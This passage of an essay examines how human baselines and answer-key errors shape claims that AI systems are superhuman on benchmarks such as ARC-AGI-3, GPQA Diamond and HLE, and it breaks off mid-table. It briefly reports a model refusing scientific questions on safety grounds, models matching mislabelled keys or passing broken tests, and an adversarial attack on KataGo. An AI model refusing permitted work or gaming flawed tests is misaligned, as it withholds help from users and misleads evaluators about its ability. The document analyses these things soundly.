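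On most SuperGLUE tasks, the systems had to answer every test question, while people answered only a sample. People scored 89.0% on their 100 BoolQ questions and the best system scored 92.4% on the full set, a lead equivalent to three or four questions in the human sample. On SQuAD 1.1, people could lose points just because two of them highlighted slightly different stretches of the same correct answer. Declerck and colleagues think this method probably understated human performance.

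Pay was lowest on ReCoRD, a reading task for which 2,257 online workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. They scored 91.7, against 96.4 for the best system. Declerck and colleagues suggest that poor pay may explain part of the gap. That is plausible, but no one reran the task with better pay, and workers paid $23.75 an hour also scored lower than machines on BoolQ and two other tasks. Workers paid that same rate got perfect scores on two further tasks that no system had fully solved. Pay probably matters less than how hard and how clear the questions are.

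Errors in the answer key can also lower human scores more than machine scores. One MultiRC question asks what changes the motion of a moving object. The key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A sensible person will treat these answers alike and get one of them wrong. A system trained on thousands of examples by the same annotators may have learned some of their habits, and can score higher without understanding the passage any better.

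Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence for superhuman language understanding, but they also admitted that, without a fair comparison, they couldn't claim that people were still better. A badly made baseline doesn't show that a system did worse than people, and the systems of 2023 may well have been better than careful, well-paid people at some of these tasks. The audit's findings about those systems are now mostly of historical interest. Most of them were specialised models trained for the task being tested, and the general-purpose ChatGPT of the time scored only 58% on a task where people scored 100%. Models have improved enormously since then, but a baseline from 100 questions is still no more informative than it was.

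### FrontierMath: from 19% to "30 to 50%"

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI put much more effort into a human baseline for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. About 40 people competed at MIT, all either exceptional undergraduates or experts who had completed or were pursuing a graduate degree. They formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours for 23 questions. They could search the internet and write code but couldn't use generative AI. The top three teams won between $400 and $1,000, and everyone else received $150.

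The average team solved 19% of the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, or five questions, so it beat the average team by less than one question. Most teams solved between three and six. Together, the eight teams solved 35%, including all five that o4-mini got right. So whether o4-mini counted as superhuman depended on whether the human baseline was the average team or all eight teams combined.

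Epoch judged that a fair human baseline for the competition was between 20% and 30%. It considered the 19% too low because no team had an expert in each of the four advanced subjects, so every team faced questions outside its training. It considered the 35% too high because people had eight tries at each question while the model had one.

The competition was also harder than the full benchmark, because research-level problems made up 70% of its questions, compared with 40% of FrontierMath as a whole. Epoch therefore calculated the teams' results separately for each level of difficulty and weighted them to match the full benchmark. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the score for all teams combined to 52%, which is the basis for Epoch's estimate of 30 to 50%.

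Epoch doubted this last step because the same reweighting predicted that o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, when it had actually scored 19%. The easier questions in the competition may have been unusually easy for their level. If the method inflated the human results in the same proportion, the corrected range would be roughly 15 to 27%.

On the other hand, the teams were very short of time. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. A team that divided up the 23 questions had at most about an hour of one member's time for each. o4-mini needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem, and Epoch expected people to gain more than the model from a longer contest. With a week, the teams might have done far better than 50%.

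The range mattered in 2025, when models scored close to it, but they now score far above it. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three tiers that Epoch's estimate covers. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on a fourth, harder tier. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, after people had competed on the old versions. Some teams may have lost points for correct answers. But to match the models, they would need to have answered nearly all of the faulty problems correctly, which seems unlikely for teams that solved about a fifth of the questions.

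### The human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2

Epoch explained how it reached its range, so readers could disagree with particular steps, but a leaderboard usually has room for only one human score. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, listed its human panel at 100% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC-AGI-2* that they kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two attempts. This rule guaranteed the panel's 100%, which is neither one person's score nor a group average. If they had kept only the puzzles that at least two AI models could solve, a panel of those models would also have scored 100%.

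Individual participants did much worse. The 407 participants made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles, including many puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. For the final set, Chollet and colleagues report a success rate of 66% when they pool every attempt and 75% when they group the attempts by puzzle. Both figures appear to include many easier training puzzles. On the set that ARC Prize uses to score AI systems, an average of about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, or roughly half. A system that scored 60% therefore did better than the average participant, but the leaderboard placed it 40 points below humans.

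People who noticed this have argued about why the average was so low. Ambiguous puzzles no longer seem to be the main reason. If many puzzles had two or three equally reasonable answers, nobody could score much above half, but Google's Gemini Deep Think has since scored about 85%.

A more likely cause is how ARC Prize paid participants. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn the most by giving up quickly on hard puzzles and looking for easier ones. The median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes. The average would probably have been higher with a fixed list of puzzles and no time limit.

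The selection rule must also have let in, by luck, some puzzles that few people can solve. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, there is about a 26% chance that at least two will succeed.

The same confusion affects comparisons between versions of a benchmark. For ARC-AGI-1, the leaderboard listed a human score of 98%, which one person achieved on 100 private puzzles. ARC-AGI-2's human score of 100% makes it look slightly easier for people, although Chollet and colleagues designed it to take more thought.

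### Twelve accountants

In October 2026 the company Mercor published a comparison in which Claude Opus 5 outscored every human participant. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how the company hired 12 licensed accountants to work through four month-end closes. For each close, they searched a company's files for the right figures, did the calculations and delivered a table of results. Their average accuracy was about 37%, and results ranged from zero to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most human attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

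When AI became superhuman at these tasks depends on the choice of baseline. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in the spring of 2025, which was enough to claim superhuman performance over the average accountant. GPT-5 later reached about 69%, nearly double the average but well below the best human result, so the same claim about the best accountant would have had to wait for a later model.

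The 37% average doesn't measure how much of their ordinary work accountants get right. The task writers had originally designed the problems to defeat AI models, so they filled them with easily missed details, and overlooking one number could ruin most of a result. They expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one 55%. Barton calls the participants junior, but they averaged five and a half years of experience, so it is debatable which figure to compare them with. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and had never worked for the companies in the tasks. Barton acknowledges these limits and says the tasks happened to test what models do best, such as following detailed instructions, and left out work like talking to clients.

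Mercor sells evaluation work and data for AI, so it has a commercial interest in people caring about results like these. I doubt that interest explains a gap between 37% and 100%, but it is a reason for another group to repeat the study with accountants it recruits itself.

### Better baselines and fuller reports

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if researchers reported how they made their baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Under this standard, a developer that includes a human baseline should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how it recruited them. It should give their scores with a measure of uncertainty and describe any differences between their test and the AI's. It should also report the time and resources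 they had, how long they spent, and what motivated them to do well.

The standard includes a sample answer about a fictional study, in which 15 scientists with doctorates have eight hours for the test and earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. That is far more than $3.60 an hour. McCaslin and colleagues have a practical reason to care about participants' effort, since a baseline that is too low makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In an advertisement, a low baseline makes the model look more impressive. But the standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could test five unmotivated volunteers and still comply if it reported this clearly.

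Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing every person's individual answers, which would help even more. Readers could then calculate the average, the majority vote and the best score themselves, so the testers would no longer have to choose one for them.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, made an unusually strong baseline for eight tasks in AI research. The person or model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, and the same AI coder does the programming for both. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to their tasks, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each one to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. People and models had the same limits of 40 hours on a graphics processor and 120 hours in total. At least two experts attempted each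 task, and the baseline is their best attempt. A model's result is an average over six runs, so this part of the comparison favours people.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, still outperformed the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn divide the computation the experts needed to reach a given score by the computation the model needed. For Opus 5.5 this ratio was 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so the model needed less than half as much computation as the experts. This is far better evidence of superhuman performance than a lead over online workers, because critics can't easily object that the experts were unqualified, unprepared or underpaid. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, or about $220,000 for 24 runs, compared with $282 for a run by Opus 5.5. Few benchmark makers will spend that much on people, which is probably the main reason weak baselines are so common.

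Romero and colleagues would replace the single group with an estimate for all of humanity. For each question they estimate *p*, the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly, and define its difficulty as

−log_B(*p*)

where *B* is the base of the scale. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer has difficulty 3. Like the "maths IQ" scale, this measures a system by how few people can match it.

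Nobody has tested the world's population, so Romero and colleagues start from large existing datasets, such as international school tests, and use a language model to adjust the results for differences in age, schooling, health and so on. The model's adjustments therefore help determine what counts as human level. The best version of the method had low errors on groups whose results were already known. That is encouraging, but it doesn't check the final step from the people in the datasets to everyone else.

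### When a system beats every group

Someone who favours thresholds can reply that these problems are temporary, because the choice of people stops mattering once a system beats every group. Claude Opus 5 beat both the average accountant and the best one, so it makes no difference which of them Mercor puts on the chart. McCaslin and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They let developers leave out a human baseline if earlier, weaker models have already scored far above experts, because the comparison would no longer be informative.

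I think the reply is right about many benchmarks, including FrontierMath today. It is less convincing when the lead is small. In TasteVal, Claude Fable 5.1 had a ratio of 1.68 against the experts, but the 95% interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been worse than the best attempts. Fable 5.1 could still count as superhuman there if the baseline is a typical expert, but not if it is the best one.

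The reply also covers only groups that somebody has tested. No benchmark has a baseline from a group like the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence. On a test with an answer key, such as FrontierMath, no system can score higher than the people who wrote the key. To do better than everyone together, a system needs a task like those in TasteVal, where the score can keep rising beyond the best human attempt.

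## What a score near 100% can show

A system that outscores every group of people on a test has still only answered the questions on that test, and its answers were graded against a key. These limits matter little when comparing scores of 40% and 70%, but near 100% the few remaining points can be smaller than the chance variation in the score or the share of mistakes in the key.

### How many questions a claim needs

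A test's questions are normally a sample of the questions people care about, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. If a person or system answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the usual 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the score that the same person or system would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

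People scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions from BoolQ, the yes-or-no task in SuperGLUE, and the formula gives a range from 83% to 95%. The Wilson interval, which is a little more accurate for shares close to 0 or 1, gives 81% to 94%. The best system scored 92.4%, which lies inside both ranges, although *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* lists BoolQ among the tasks where machines outperformed people. The system answered the full test of more than 3,000 questions, so its score is uncertain by only about one point, and nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the human score. If the people and the system were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur more than one time in four.

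The formula fails for a perfect score because it gives an interval of zero width. The range of plausible error rates can instead be found from the chance of a perfect score. If a system's true error rate is *r*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* questions is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 6% and 50 questions, that chance is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. So a system with no errors in 50 questions may still get nearly 6% of such questions wrong. As a rule of thumb, the highest error rate compatible with a perfect score is 3/*n*. Showing that a system is right at least 99% of the time takes about 300 questions without a mistake, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000.

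Many well-known benchmarks have too few questions to show that a model's error rate is close to zero. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, has 198 questions, so even a perfect score would be consistent with a true error rate of 1.5%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, with a confidence interval from about 93% to 98%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 95.3%, is two questions behind. When Epoch AI measured 84.8% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard error was 2.6 points, so the result was consistent with Google's own figure of 86.4%. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because the top three scores on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard were all between 94.7% and 95.5%.

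Scoring rules can change a score far more than chance does. Claude Fable 5 refuses some scientific questions for safety reasons, and Vals AI let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those instead. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond under this arrangement, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The lower figure mostly reflects Anthropic's policy and is a poor measure of the model's scientific knowledge, but it is more relevant to a user who needs those answers from Fable 5 itself.

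### Wrong answers in the key

If a share *e* of the key is wrong, a system that is always right scores about 1 − *e*. More generally, a system's expected score is

(1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

where *a* is its accuracy on the correctly keyed questions and *m* is the share of wrongly keyed questions on which it gives the key's wrong answer. A perfect answerer has *a* = 1 and *m* = 0. Any score above 1 − *e* requires a positive *m*, which means that the system has matched some of the mistakes.

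A system can learn such mistakes if its training data contain the same kinds of errors as the answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that many keys in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, treat percentage growth or depreciation as linear. For example, such a key would value a $20,000 car that loses 10% of its value each year at $16,000 after two years. The correct figure is $16,200, so a system that does the mathematics properly is marked wrong.

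A system can match a wrong key without having memorised it. Some faulty questions have two defensible answers, and a capable system will pick the keyed one about half the time. Others contain a slip so obvious that an expert can tell which answer the writer meant. The limit of 1 − *e* is therefore approximate. Matching errors is stronger evidence of memorisation when a system does it far more often than other systems do. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses agreement with suspected mislabels to look for models trained too closely on a benchmark.

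*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used a recheck of MMLU questions by Gema and colleagues, which flagged errors in 374 of 5,984 (6.25%). The rate was higher outside science and mathematics (7.0%) than within them (4.7%). A perfect answerer would score about 94% and would have to reproduce 84% of the errors to reach a near-perfect threshold of 99%, so the threshold would reward wrong answers. The flagged questions were also much harder for models than the rest, as one would expect if most models tend to answer them correctly and lose the point.

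Estimates of the share of faulty questions in GPQA Diamond range from 3.5% to about 8%. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts disagreed with the question writers about seven of the 198 questions, or 3.5%. Land and Bikel's statistical method flagged six of 165, or 3.6%. In their wider validation, 81% of flagged items and 3% of unflagged ones were mislabelled or subjective. If those rates held here, about ten of the 165 questions would be faulty, or 6%. labindex, a catalogue of benchmarks, reports that Epoch AI put the figure at about 8%. If the lowest estimate is right, a perfect answerer would score almost exactly the 96.3% that GPT-6 Astra did. If the highest is right, Astra must have matched the key on more than half of the faulty questions. Either way, the remaining few points are very weak evidence of how much science a model knows.

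Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) probably has the worst answer key of the three, partly because of how its makers chose the questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which built HLE with nearly 1,000 contributors, rejected questions that leading models could already answer. Models made more than 70,000 attempts, and only about 13,000 questions went on to human review. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and that models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% of submissions to 21% of the questions that human reviewers must check for errors.

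Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. One wrong answer concerned a technique in which a small "draft" model proposes text and a larger model accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the larger model accepts the text if the two models are identical. The answer key gave less than 100% of the time, on the grounds that computer chips round numbers slightly differently, but in theory the answer is exactly 100%.

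On text-only questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Over the whole text-only set, it rose from 33% to 43%. Those two gains imply that the changed questions make up about a quarter of the set, and the results for most of the other models tested imply nearly the same fraction. Some changes only corrected notation, so the share of wrong answers is presumably lower. In the exam makers' own check of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The gains may be inflated. Human experts made the final decisions when Zhai and colleagues revised the key, but they used models' attempts as evidence, which may have shifted the key towards answers that models tend to give.

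| Benchmark | Estimated share of faulty questions | Approximate score of a perfect answerer | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6% | 94% | Above 90% |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.5% to 8% | 92% to 96.5% | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| HLE | Perhaps 18% to 25% | 75% to 82% | 53% (Claude Fable 5) |

The HLE score was a record when Fable 5 came out in June 2026. It was well below the likely limit, so a higher score could still show real progress.

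These error rates are estimates. *CHIRP* (2025) checked 100 questions from GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, and found that nine had wrong answers in the answer key. The interval formula puts the error rate between 3.4% and 14.6%, so a perfect answerer might score anywhere from about 85% to 97%.

Programming benchmarks check answers with software instead of a written key, but that software can also be wrong. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model has to add features to existing programs, and hidden tests decide whether it has succeeded. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. A model could still score above 70%, because some of the broken tasks had tests that let incomplete work pass. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, including 9.4%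 whose main problem was lenient tests. By their figures, a model that solved every sound task and passed every lenient one would score about 75%. The top model must therefore have passed some of the other broken tasks too, perhaps because it happened to choose the expected solution or had seen the original code in training. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

### Certifying a better-than-human system from human labels

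*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) showed that labels written by fallible people can be used to identify a system that is more accurate than they are, even though the system loses a point each time it corrects them. Several people must label every item separately, and two assumptions must hold. Without needing the right answers, the method uses the agreement among the people to calculate the highest accuracy they could have, and the system's agreement with them to calculate the lowest accuracy the system could have.

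Suppose that two equally skilled members of the mushroom society are each right with probability *p*, independently of each other. Both are right with probability *p*². They agree whenever both are right, and also when they make the same mistake, so they agree at least *p*² of the time. Their accuracy is therefore at most the square root of their agreement rate. If they agree on 81% of photographs, each is right at most 90% of the time. The same limit holds if we replace independence with the weaker first assumption, that one person is at least as likely as usual to be right when another is right.

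For a larger group, the upper limit on average human accuracy is

*U* = √(average agreement over all pairs)

The strict version of *U* also pairs each person with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement and raises the limit. An approximate version leaves those pairs out and gives a lower figure, which can be slightly too low if the people differ in skill.

The lower limit on the system's accuracy is *L*, the share of items on which it matches the people's combined answer, such as a majority vote. This relies on the second assumption, that when the majority is wrong, the system is more likely to give the right answer than the same wrong one. Scoring it against the majority then marks more of its right answers wrong than its wrong answers right, so *L* understates its accuracy. If *L* is greater than *U*, the system is more accurate than the average person in the group.

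Say three members label the photographs and each pair agrees on 81% of them. The approximate limit is 90%. The strict one is

√((3 × 1 + 6 × 0.81) / 9) ≈ 93.5%

A system that matches the majority on 95% of photographs is above both, so it is more accurate than the average member. With only 100 photographs, the lead could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues add a confidence score that rises with the number of items and the size of the lead.

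They first tested the method on two tasks with known answers, in which ten online workers named the most common colour or shape in each of 100 computer-generated images. Both assumptions held, and the true accuracies fell on the correct side of the limits. They then applied the method to published results on language tasks. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, average human accuracy could be at most 90.4% by the strict limit and 87.9% by the approximate one. A model called SemBERT matched the human labels 91.9% of the time. On a test that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the best model scored 97.1%, above the strict limit of 96.0% and the approximate limit of 93.9%. No model passed the limits on a version with five grades of sentiment.

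Xu and colleagues calculated a confidence of 99.99% for SemBERT using the approximate limit. The strict limit gives only about 70%. Both figures also depend on the two assumptions being true.

The method fails when the system shares the people's mistakes. Suppose the majority is wrong on ten of 100 photographs, and a system trained on the society's old notes repeats eight of those mistakes but gets 88 of the other 90 photographs right. It matches the majority on 96 photographs, so the method puts its accuracy at 96% or more, but it can't be right on more than 90. Shared mistakes among the people themselves are less dangerous because they raise agreement and therefore *U*. This can keep a superhuman system from qualifying, but it won't make a system qualify wrongly.

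This weakness matters for the language results because developers trained those models on labels from the same kind of people who wrote the answer key. The image models that Xu and colleagues used to check the second assumption had learned from generated pictures, so they had little chance to pick up human errors. The MMLU finding is more encouraging, since the models mostly failed to match the key's wrong answers. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of labels known to be right to test the assumptions. This seems essential for any model trained on human labels.

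Testers can also ask new experts to judge the items on which the system and the answer key disagree, without telling them which answer came from the system. If the experts side with the system most of the time, errors in the key were lowering its score. The experts should also recheck some of the items on which the system and the key agree, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss any mistakes the two share.

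### Averages and worst cases

Accuracy is an average over separate questions, and real work often consists of steps that depend on one another. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, and one failure ruins the whole, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time. At 99.99% per step, that rises to about 99%. Likewise, a person who gets each figure in an account right 95% of the time will get 20 figures in a row right only about 36% of the time.

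The calculation underestimates a system that checks its work. If the system corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of finishing the task rises from 37% to 90%. A benchmark of single questions doesn't measure this ability, so two models with the same accuracy can differ widely on long tasks.

Averages also hide weaknesses that an opponent can look for. The best-known case is in Go, where open-source programs such as KataGo became far stronger than any human player after AlphaGo's victories. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones, and then surrounded KataGo's ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at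 superhuman strength, although ordinary amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

People could learn the trick too. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, and in 2024 several of the same researchers tested this and two other defences, including a different type of neural network. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won roughly 80 to 90% of their games, mostly with variations on the same ring.

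KataGo still counts as superhuman by the usual standard, since it beat strong players who played normally. But the attack shows that "better than humans at Go" can mean better on average or better against anyone who is trying to win, and that the first doesn't imply the second. A professional who fell for the ring once would probably spot it in the next game, while a program whose training has ended can keep losing to it. *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance*, a forum discussion, makes the same distinction for the video game *StarCraft II*, where an AI beat top players in normal play but lost to tactics designed against it. One commenter points out that if a system loses 5% of its games, it matters a lot whether an opponent can steer play towards those losses.

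Like KataGo's record in normal play, a benchmark score shows how well a system performs when nobody is searching for its mistakes. If a spam filter catches 99% of a random sample of spam, it will probably catch about the same share of tomorrow's spam, provided senders don't change what they do. But senders who can try thousands of variations will look for the 1% that gets through and send more of it.

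### When 99.9% is worth asking for

A low error rate on a test can still mean many errors in use. For example, a system might check a million prescriptions a year, a job the average pharmacist gets right 98% of the time. Raising the system's accuracy from 97.9% to 98.1% would make it superhuman under the baseline threshold and prevent 2,000 errors a year. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% would prevent 9,000, but the label wouldn't change because the system would already be superhuman. For a hospital, a fixed high threshold is closer to what matters than the average person's score.

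The hospital still needs to know how accurate its pharmacists are to decide when to switch. If they are 98% accurate and the hospital waits for a 99.9% system, the pharmacists will make 20,000 errors a year when a 99% system would make 10,000. The argument for waiting is stronger if the system's errors are more dangerous than the pharmacists', or if the system makes the same mistake in every hospital at once. Accuracy alone can't show whether either is true, because it counts every error equally, whether harmless or fatal.

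Supporting a claim of 99.9% accuracy also requires a much better test than most benchmarks. The test needs thousands of questions and an answer key with fewer than one error per 1,000 answers. For many subjects, people can't write a key that accurate at a reasonable cost.

For some tasks, such as formal mathematical proofs, they don't have to, because software can check an answer that nobody knew beforehand.

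People still have to state the task correctly. In one broken SWE-Bench Pro task, the instructions specified a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. The test ran as written, but its author had written the wrong requirement. A mathematical statement can be wrong in the same way, although experts can usually check one statement much more easily than a long proof.

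High accuracy also matters less for safety where a reliable checker exists. If a system can prove only 60% of the statements it is given, and the checker rejects every faulty proof, users sometimes get no answer but never get a false proof. They therefore don't have to trust the system's score.

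## A worked case: ARC-AGI-3

Games, like formal proofs, need no answer key, because software can detect when a player has won. ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3, the third version of its puzzle benchmark, from 135 small computer games. At its launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Whether that score put Astra above the human baseline depends on choices about the games, the scoring formula, the human players and the harness, the software that handles a model's memory, tools and prompts during a test.

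### Games without instructions

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to experiment. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, the games' designers left out words, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They wanted players to need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and creatures with goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

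ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practice on the public games is less useful.

### From moves to a score

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It therefore scores how many actions a system needs to complete an unfamiliar level. If the human baseline is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the level score is

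(*h* / *a*)²

up to a cap. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. At 20 actions it would score 25%. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try everything until something works. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a system at five times the human number of actions, so in practice the system in the first example would be cut off at 50 and score nothing.

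Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 ≈ 47%

The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

Thinking time and computing costs don't affect the score. A model could calculate for an hour between moves, while people had about 20 minutes for a whole game. The action count measures how much experience of a game a player needs to learn it, so a system can be superhuman by this measure and still cost more than a person. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game attempted, plus $5 for each one solved.

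### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two numbers measure different things. The 0.26% is one model's efficiency score. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% follows from a selection rule. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished it.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 attempts by people at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. People probably did worse on the private games, which are harder. But half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so some people might have succeeded if they had kept going.

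The share of games finished differs from a score under ARC Prize's formula, which also gives credit for completing some of the levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, since its models were doing badly at the time, but 48% is plausible given the completion rates. The "100%" misled at least some readers. Alberto's July newsletter article, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, said that humans "reliably score >90%".

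momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", because the rules guarantee people a high score and punish anything below human level. Francois Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied to critics in an online discussion that the formula follows a standard measure from robot navigation. He also pointed out that many of the testers were unemployed or under-employed, whereas many other benchmarks use people with doctorates as their baseline.

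The criticism of the 100% human score is right, but people were still far ahead of the models at launch. The average tester scored 48%, while the models scored below 1%.

### The new baseline in April

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions a tester had needed to complete it. On 14 April, ARC Prize replaced it with the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%.

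ARC Prize gave a reason for each change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest possible number of actions out of reach, and a baseline set by one of the best runs made such luck matter too much. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not reach 100%, because their results on the other levels could not make up for the weak one.

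Suppose a system beats the baseline by a wide margin on the first four levels of a five-level game but needs 25% more actions than the baseline on the fifth. It scores 64% on that level. Its score for the game is 88% under the old cap and 98% under a cap of 115%. The technical report's formula allows higher scores than its text does, because it limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring, so a level score can reach about 132%. By that formula, the system gets 100% for the game. A perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that a system matched the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize has described it that way.

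The two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for both people and AI. This is probably partly because the second-best player and the median player are often the same person. If three people complete a level, the median player is the second best. If two do, ARC Prize uses the slower one, who is also the second best. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people reached the end.

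The "median player" is therefore better than the median of everyone who played. Only two of 12 people finished the game sp80, so the baseline for its last level comes from the slower of those two. A system that completes that level in fewer actions than the baseline has done better than 11 of the 12 people.

### From under 1% to 100%

No model scored above 0.5% in the technical report's April table. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. GPT-6 Astra followed on 2 September.

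ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores for Astra, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. In an adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The benchmark score can't show a lead of that size, because matching the baseline on every level is enough to score 100%.

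ARC Prize found that once leading models understand a game's rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to win the games. The size of Astra's lead is less certain, because the testers earned $5 for solving a game and nothing extra for using few actions. They would probably have used fewer actions if ARC Prize had paid them to.

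A low action count also does not show that a system learns the way people do. Astra wrote itself compressed notes, almost like algebra, with coordinates, rules and planned sequences of moves. ARC Prize's recordings of people show their moves but not their thoughts. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence, with recordings of people thinking aloud as they explored the games.

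Later models' scores confirmed that Astra's result was not a fluke. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores with both harnesses from the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. ARC Prize's own list puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness. This is presumably an adapter score, since the model scored 81.2% with the standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
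|---|---|---|
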